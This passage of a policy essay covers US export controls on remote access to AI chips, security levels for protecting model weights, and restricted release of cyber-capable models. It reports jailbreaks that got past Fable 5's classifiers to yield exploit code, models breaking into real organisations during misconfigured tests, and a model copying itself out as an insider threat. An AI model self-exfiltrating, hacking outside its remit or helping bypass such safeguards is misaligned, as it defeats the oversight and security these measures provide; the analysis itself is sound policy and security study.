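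Suppose an American company receives an order for servers from a data centre in Japan. It has to work through these steps:

1. The seller gets the results of the data centre's customer checks. They must show whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly, so a spin-off registered elsewhere still counts.
2. It looks for indirect users. Holland & Knight explain that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
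3. It adds up the computing power that all of them receive. The limit is 12 million TPP, which National Law Review converts to 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.
4. It includes linked data centres, which are separate sites connected so that they share work as a single pool. The connection can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting half the chips in another city.
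5. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.
6. Above the limit, the seller applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case. Below it, the seller may ship if no other rule requires a licence, but it must tell the data centre that a later change of use could need one.

The presumption in step 5 is the rule's best feature. TSMC could plausibly say in its defense that it believed Sophgo's description of its chips, but a server maker can no longer benefit from a customer's silence. Even without a refusal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

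The control also continues to apply to the chips after delivery. If the Japanese data centre signs up a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it bought the servers second-hand.

#### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. WilmerHale add that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition the licence would lift. The threatened penalty is "future export restrictions", so an operator that ignored the deadline might lose its supply of new chips but keep renting out the ones it has.

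The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees next. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule contradicts itself, because its introduction says that data centres serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, while the operative text exempts them.

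The exemption is also hard to police. A social media company that rents chips to rank videos could train a chatbot on them at night, and enforcement would depend on the data centre's operator noticing.

#### Licences for five countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how well the country's own export controls work and how far the country cooperates with American investigators. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers must report shipments every month. The exemption covers no other requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

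### What still fits under the limit

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Dividing the limit by the bit length shows how much training it still allows. With 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second

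Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, would take about 386 days. The largest known runs use more than 10^26 operations, which would take over ten years.

One data centre therefore can't host a frontier training run for a Chinese company without a licence, but it could still host a useful one. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same processing power as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would complete the same training in about five months.

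#### Several providers at once

The rule counts computing power at one data centre or across linked ones. Under that wording, a customer could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected providers without crossing it. The table shows how long a training run would take if the work divided perfectly among the providers.

| Unlinked providers, each at the limit | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
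|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 5 | 77 days | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 39 days | 1.1 years |

Training across distant sites would be slower, because the chips have to exchange results and connections between sites are much slower than those inside a building. But the work of running a finished model is easy to divide, since each user's question is a separate job. A company could rent chips from ten providers to serve its customers and keep its own for training.

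BIS has some answers to this. If the customer joined the sites into a single training system, BIS could argue that they had become linked, even if no provider knew about the others. It can also notify a company individually that particular shipments need a licence. The older rule still applies at small data centres. If a provider owns 1,000 H100s and rents 750 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips total less than 12 million TPP, but BIS would say that the customer is the provider's main user and that the chips needed a licence.

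The law firms also describe the limit differently. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access received by "companies" covered by the rule, which suggests that the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. Katten describes it as a limit on what one company receives and advises operators to track each customer group. On Katten's reading, a data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 750 H100s each.

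Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe discussions of such splitting at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Several participants thought that if a customer could divide a sensitive job between about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. For this rule, that would be about 76 H100s, and many universities and start-ups rent clusters of that size.

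#### Data centres in the United States

The rule covers chips that have left the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in a Texas data centre haven't been exported, so a Chinese company can rent more than 12 million TPP there without triggering the new requirement. Large American cloud companies may turn such a customer away or check it carefully, but this rule doesn't require either.

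### What a cloud provider can check

A cloud provider already measures each customer's usage for billing and can cut a customer off at once, whereas a chip seller can't recall a server that has reached Shenzhen. But the provider can't recall a model that the customer has already downloaded, so it has to notice the problem during the training run.

The provider first checks who the customer is and who owns it, by asking for company registers and identifying the people behind the shareholders. The contract bans resale and gives the provider a right to audit. These measures stop a Chinese company that rents under its own name or through an obvious subsidiary, but they work badly against a newly formed company with a nominee owner or a reseller that won't name its customers. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked customers have already hidden behind intermediaries.

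Providers could also report large training runs to the government, which could compare reports from several providers and spot a customer whose activity would not look suspicious to any single provider. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require this of American cloud companies with foreign customers, initially for runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the requirement had taken effect. Even if it had, a customer could have stayed below the threshold by splitting a run or training a smaller model.

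A provider can learn more from the pattern of a customer's use, without reading any of the customer's data. A large training run typically keeps hundreds of chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Serving a finished model needs less traffic between machines, and demand rises and falls with the users' day. But these patterns don't show what a model is for, so they are a poor way to make the distinction the exemption requires, between a chatbot and a large recommender system. A careful customer can also disguise them with pauses and meaningless calculations.

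To catch a customer who splits work between accounts, providers would have to compare payment details, login times and how jobs start and stop. Tang and Tran warn that this monitoring would mostly affect lawful users, such as academics and small companies, and would need limits on what providers keep and who can see it. Some participants in their discussions replied that a well-chosen threshold would spare nearly all of these users, because ordinary jobs use far less computing power than frontier training.

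One compromise is to check customers strictly only if they want to rent the newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and to leave access to older chips fairly open. Participants thought this was "quite doable" abroad because BIS can attach conditions to chip exports. Whatever the threshold, several new customers who each rent about 700 H100s deserve a closer look, especially if one bank account pays for them all.

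### Objections from operators and host countries

Data-centre operators object that the limit is low. It is less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. Operators also have to ask customers who owns them and show the answers to a foreign supplier, which some customers will resent. Lenders have a new risk to assess, since a data centre that loses its biggest tenant or its chip supply may not repay its loans.

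The host countries could lose more. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore is assessing a rule that could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a downgrade of their status under American export rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These risks give governments that have provided land and electricity for data centres a strong reason to want suppliers outside Washington's control.

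Tang and Tran expect some customers to look for computing power elsewhere. Demand could shift to non-American cloud companies, or Chinese companies that can no longer rent could buy more smuggled chips. The shift to foreign cloud companies seems the smaller danger for now, because the rule applies to American-controlled chips whoever owns the data centre, and Huawei can't make enough chips to replace them. Smuggling is more serious because a rented chip, unlike a smuggled one, stays where an inspector can find it, and its owner can cut off the customer's access.

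### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

When BIS announced the rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale reads the announcement's wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule at all.

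That disagreement could affect how well the rule works, because an agency with little enthusiasm for a rule can weaken it without changing the text. BIS will interpret the unclear passages and help decide each licence application, and case-by-case review leaves it free to approve a great deal, as it did with the H200.

BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed Congress's permission. WilmerHale note that BIS issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law, and they doubt that existing law supports every part of the rule. The bill would give the rule a firmer legal basis and could also let BIS restrict foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. The House has passed the bill, but its sponsors will have to start again if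 the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

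## Protecting weights and methods from theft

A government or company that steals a finished model doesn't need to own or rent 100,000 chips to train one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate RAND uses, a thief with the weights can run a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

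RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the study, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. The study's five security levels have become the usual way to discuss how well a company protects its models.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories.

| Category | Attacks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
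| Unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software, whether or not a fix exists |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords or finding exposed ones |
| Broken access control | 4 | Flaws or hidden backdoors in the system that decides who may enter |
| Going round the defences | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies and less secure ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and copying a model through its answers |
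| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, and signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromised equipment, software or contractors |
| People | 5 | Bribes, threats and planted job candidates |

Hackers or spies have already used the vast majority of these attacks against real targets. A company can't make up for weak defenses against one category of attack by spending more on another, because a thief will attack where the defenses are weakest. Eight of the attacks are probably beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

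The public record also understates what states can do. Intrusions by the most capable groups usually go undiscovered for years, and several of RAND's experts said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed state theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Five attackers, five levels

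RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each class as the security needed to stop those attackers. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main requirements | Cost in speed and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, restricted access, multifactor login, updates within about two weeks | Very little, since commercial products provide most of it |
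| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, a log of every access, outside testing | Staff can't keep weights on a laptop and have to log in again often |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and insiders | A few central copies, software that hinders copying, two-person approval, background checks | Some common research tools no longer work, and sensitive changes wait for a security review |
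| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights on separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use | Standard cloud services probably won't do, and data centres may need a different layout |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | Engineers can't connect outside equipment even to fix an urgent fault |

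The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows, because SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that state cares about most.

Moving from SL2 to SL3 is already expensive. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a company with 3,000 employees would need 150. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight.

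RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, so a company that has implemented every SL4 measure might still be vulnerable to a state. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

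### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs guarding, because one that a researcher has forgotten on an ordinary server can be stolen even if the rest of the system is very secure. At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few central places, and staff can't freely make more copies.

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights lowers the risk of theft. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would steal the weights in a given year. If 2,000 employees have access, the chance of at least one theft is 18% a year. With 100, it falls to 1%. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, but others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

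Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. A researcher can use a program to ask the model questions, or even adjust its behaviour, without getting access to the weights. The security team has to examine that program carefully, because a function that reveals a small part of the weights can reveal all of them if someone runs it often enough.

Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest or deceived employee. At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and copying the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. An emergency override that skips the second approval would remove most of this protection.

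Deception may be a bigger danger than bribery. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anyone and tailor the story to the target. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hear about a transparency project, and one who wants slower progress about a plan to slow it down. Colleagues sometimes notice that something is wrong. In almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND. But someone has to act on the warning, and the managers of A. Q. Khan's Dutch employer were slow to do so.

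### Encryption while the model runs

Companies routinely encrypt stored weights and weights in transit. But the chip needs unencrypted weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the surrounding computer might read them then. Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the hardware, which holds the key and keeps it from the rest of the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the best next step, although in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips wasn't ready for large-scale use.

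Chip-based protection still has gaps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection and that commercial designs don't claim to resist physical attacks on the chip. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. Chip makers need years to add new protections, so an AI company that wants them in 2029 has to start negotiating long before then.

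### Slowing down the way out

A limit on outgoing data works even when the other defences have failed and nobody has noticed. A model of one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer takes about nine days. A security team that checks its alarms every morning would have a good chance of catching it, but no chance of catching the faster transfer.

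RAND proposes far lower limits. One option at SL3 is to allow at most 50 accounts one gigabyte each per month. At SL4, a protected site might limit all the data that leaves it in a year to 5% of the size of the weights, with hardware such as a deliberately slow cable enforcing the cap. A thief may not need the whole file, because models still work fairly well with less precise weights and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size.

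| Limit on outgoing data | Full terabyte | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts, all working together | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |

The lowest limit would make it very hard to serve the public. Five per cent of a terabyte a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 23 million words a day at six bytes a word. A chatbot that gives a million people 500 words each a day sends out 500 million. Compressing the text would let through perhaps three or four times as many words. The company could also divide the service among many protected sites, but then it would have more copies of the weights to guard. This may be why output limits started what RAND calls a "heated debate", in which some experts considered them extremely useful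 and practical and others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

The method also depends on the weights being much larger than the model's normal output. If small models become dangerous, a limit loose enough for useful work will also let the weights out quickly. Limiting network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so guards still have to search people and equipment.

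### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published its draft standard a year later. The group includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The security chiefs of OpenAI and several other companies contributed to the draft, which says they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and background checks. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, backed by up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

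The design is a private network with no outside connection. It can link several buildings, but only through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. The weights are kept inside this network in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits the data that can leave it. Enclaves may not be connected directly to one another, and larger transfers must be made on encrypted drives. Nobody may bring a wireless device, camera or microphone into the protected area.

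This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the chips normally exchange results constantly over fast connections. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could instead carry the updates between buildings once a day. They don't know whether this would work, and they also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could be secure enough to make carrying updates by hand unnecessary.

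Such isolation would ruin a company that depends on its chatbot for income. The draft is meant for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is worth more inside the laboratory than on sale. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so on the Task Force's timetable the protection might arrive only just in time, or too late.

Two other problems may need outside help. Private background checks might not be thorough enough, in which case governments would have to share information or grant clearances. Training data from outside can also contain hidden attacks that nobody can yet detect reliably. The draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat too, but leaves specific measures to a later version.

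Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called security against a superpower implausible and settled for stopping terrorists and insiders. The Task Force's own list of unsolved problems partly supports their pessimism. But both positions lead to similar work for the next few years, because every SL5 system must be built on a working SL3 system.

### What the companies claim

Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the industry and give little information about Google's present defences.

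Anthropic uses its own scale, but the defences it announced when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are close to RAND's SL3. They are meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, and they include two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed its standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. SL3 does cover these employees, who are the insiders best placed to steal a model.

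Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change also removes the strongest incentive Anthropic had given itself to finish its security work on time.

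Outside estimates of the companies' security are lower than the levels the companies aim for. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from April 2025, made the informed guess that its fictional leading American company would be at SL2 in early 2026, still working towards SL3 and with hardly any defence against states. A company that published enough detail for outsiders to grade its defences would also help attackers, so independent audits with confidential access would be better than published claims.

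### Leaks and break-ins

The known lapses mostly involved trusted people and ordinary mistakes:

- In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Nobody could recall the copies, and in July Meta published the weights of the next version itself.
- In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology, The New York Times reported the following year. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police, because it believed that the intruder was a private individual.
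- In September 2023 it became known that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. A sharing link had given access to far more than they intended.
- In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

According to RAND, LLaMA was definitely a case of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly, and Mistral's model was arguably another. SL3 prohibits outside services from holding the weights. That rule would have prevented Mistral's leak, but it would also have prevented the early customer from using its own copy.

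In 2026, disclosures about safety tests raised similar doubts about engineering discipline. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but a company that wrongly believes a test network is sealed may be making the same mistake about the network that holds its models.

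### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he copied confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service from May 2022 to May 2023. They first put the number at more than 500 and later at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer.

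Prosecutors said that the Chinese start-up Rongshu had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and that he founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An intern allegedly used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

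In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

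On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding on the trade-secret counts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

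Google had several chances to notice the theft. The uploads continued for almost a year, and badge records showed Ding in the office while he was in China. A routine comparison of badge entries with travel or login records might have caught that discrepancy. Limits on the volume of outgoing data would not have helped. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages, which even at a megabyte a page is only about two gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the size of the one-terabyte model.

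### Why methods are harder to guard

Ding took know-how, which a company can't secure in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work from weights to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. A technique exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at the same time, and some of the best are short enough to explain in a conversation.

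The methods are also valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much compute for the same result. If it stole all the methods it was missing, a training run that would have cost $800 million would cost about $100 million, and every later run would be cheaper too.

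Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 kinds of attack on such knowledge. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. An employee may give away a secret in a conference talk or a casual conversation without meaning to harm the company.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. The report defines five insight security levels, parallel to those for weights. The first two are mostly routine good practice. At the third, a company classifies its information, divides its network and runs a programme against insider threats. The top two levels involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

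A company can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. It might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights. But protecting the methods more strongly than the weights makes little sense, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Secrecy about methods also stops being useful sooner, as others showed by quickly imitating OpenAI's first reasoning model. A few more months of secrecy may justify the third level, but the top two would be much harder to justify for a technique that competitors are likely to rediscover within the year.

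### What secrecy costs

Security measures slow research, including safety research. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside them, need full access to the weights and so fail the SL3 requirements. Under the SL5 draft, interpretability researchers have to work inside the enclaves and use only pre-approved software, so trying a quick idea could mean waiting days for approval.

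Outside researchers are worse off. University scientists can study open-weight models, but they most need to see the problems that first appear in the newest models. Government testers such as AISI also need unusual access, including to versions of a model without its safeguards. A secure laboratory can admit such testers under supervision, but it then decides who gets in and may prefer those who cause little trouble.

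Compartmentalisation has a similar effect inside a company. If each employee sees only a small part of the work, fewer people can recognise that the whole is dangerous, and the threat of prosecution for leaks may deter those who do from speaking up. A protected way to report concerns to a regulator would reduce this risk without exposing the weights to theft.

Vetting may also cause a company to lose staff. If strict nationality rules drove away Chinese researchers, some would take what they know to competitors abroad.

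The case for secrecy is much stronger for weights than for methods. Restricting access to the weights inconveniences a few hundred people and protects the whole model from theft, while secrecy about methods affects everyone's daily work and mostly delays the spread of ideas. A sensible company would put most of its effort into protecting the weights, keep a few important training methods confidential, and publish its safety research. Safety research and commercially valuable methods sometimes overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

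### Closed weights as a controlled export

For a while, American export law controlled the export of some model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could still publish its weights without a licence, but sending unpublished weights to a data centre abroad could require one, depending on the destination and on who owned the company.

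The government never enforced the rule, but the classification stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster).

Dropping the export classification for model weights makes little difference to a thief, who would never have applied for a licence. It mattered more for companies' own decisions, because BIS could have refused to let a company keep a frontier model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre. The classification could also have helped prosecutors. To convict someone of economic espionage, they have to prove that the defendant meant or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and the judge in Ding's case found that they hadn't. A charge of exporting controlled weights without a licence would not have required that proof, but it would not have applied to Ding, whose case concerned secrets about chips and software for data centres.

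## Restricting who may use a model, and stopping copying through its answers

Even if nobody steals a company's weights, its model's capabilities can spread through the access it sells. One customer might use the model to plan a cyberattack, and another might collect enough answers to train a competing model. The main control on the first kind of customer is restricted release, which means offering a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to vetted users.

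### One model, two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic limited use of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to fix the flaws in their products first. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with them in place. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what Fable 5 users ask for. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable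 5 also gives worse answers about building frontier AI.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) usually unlocks only harmless material near the boundary. This margin also interrupts honest users. Anthropic reported that Opus took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the figure were 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious, 50,000 of every million sessions would be interrupted. At most 1,000 of those would be malicious, so at least 98% of the interruptions would affect users who did nothing wrong.

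In tests before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

### Who gets in

OpenAI vets applicants through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for routine defence, such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attack simulations and research into new flaws. OpenAI says that applicants may have to describe their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan to do, and that paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Even after approval, the usual safeguards apply until an administrator turns on the relaxed ones for particular staff or projects.

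GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest danger level. In September OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. As of late November, Blue approval alone did not remove Astra's standard safeguards. Users also had to belong to an organisation with Red approval, which individuals can't apply for, so independent security researchers were still waiting for access.

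Google's version of restricted access is the Fairwind Program. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google announced the model on 30 September for selected Fairwind partners only. Two weeks later, Google opened it to developers and paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for partners.

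| | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | OpenAI: Astra with relaxed safeguards | Google: Argon before its public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Organisations that run or maintain critical software | Approved businesses and some government bodies | Governments and vetted security partners |
| Main conditions | Anthropic's security requirements, and 30-day storage of all traffic | Work only on systems the customer owns or has permission to test, and no resale | Internal security teams only, strong login, and a record of employees' use |
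| What everyone else gets | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering on sensitive subjects | Astra with standard safeguards | Argon two weeks later, if they pay |

All three companies run the models on computers they control or supervise, so they can cut off a customer at once, but the customer will still know about any flaws it has already found. Intruders may also get in even when a company approves only a few customers. In April, Anthropic was investigating reports that somebody had gained unauthorised access to a version of Mythos, according to Particle News' *Google unveils Gemini Enterprise and new TPUs as Anthropic locks down Mythos*.

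### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch because of a government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June. The order, an export control directive, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

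Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could do it. If that is right, attackers could already get elsewhere whatever the bypass gave them. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it published the names of the models, so others can repeat the test.

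Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

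Lawyers writing for Mondaq call this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It was probably not the last intervention of its kind, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Two gaps in preparation made the episode worse. The company had no way to apply a rule based on nationality, so the rule became a worldwide shutdown. The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting one. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first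 measure.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wants a process set out in law, with decisions based on technical evidence. Its customers complained that a model could become unavailable without warning, and the law firm Steptoe advised its readers not to let critical work depend on a single model.

### Found in hours, fixed in weeks

Restricted release gives defenders time, so its value depends on how they use it. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* calls this time an "adaptation window", similar to Toner's adaptation buffer. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began.

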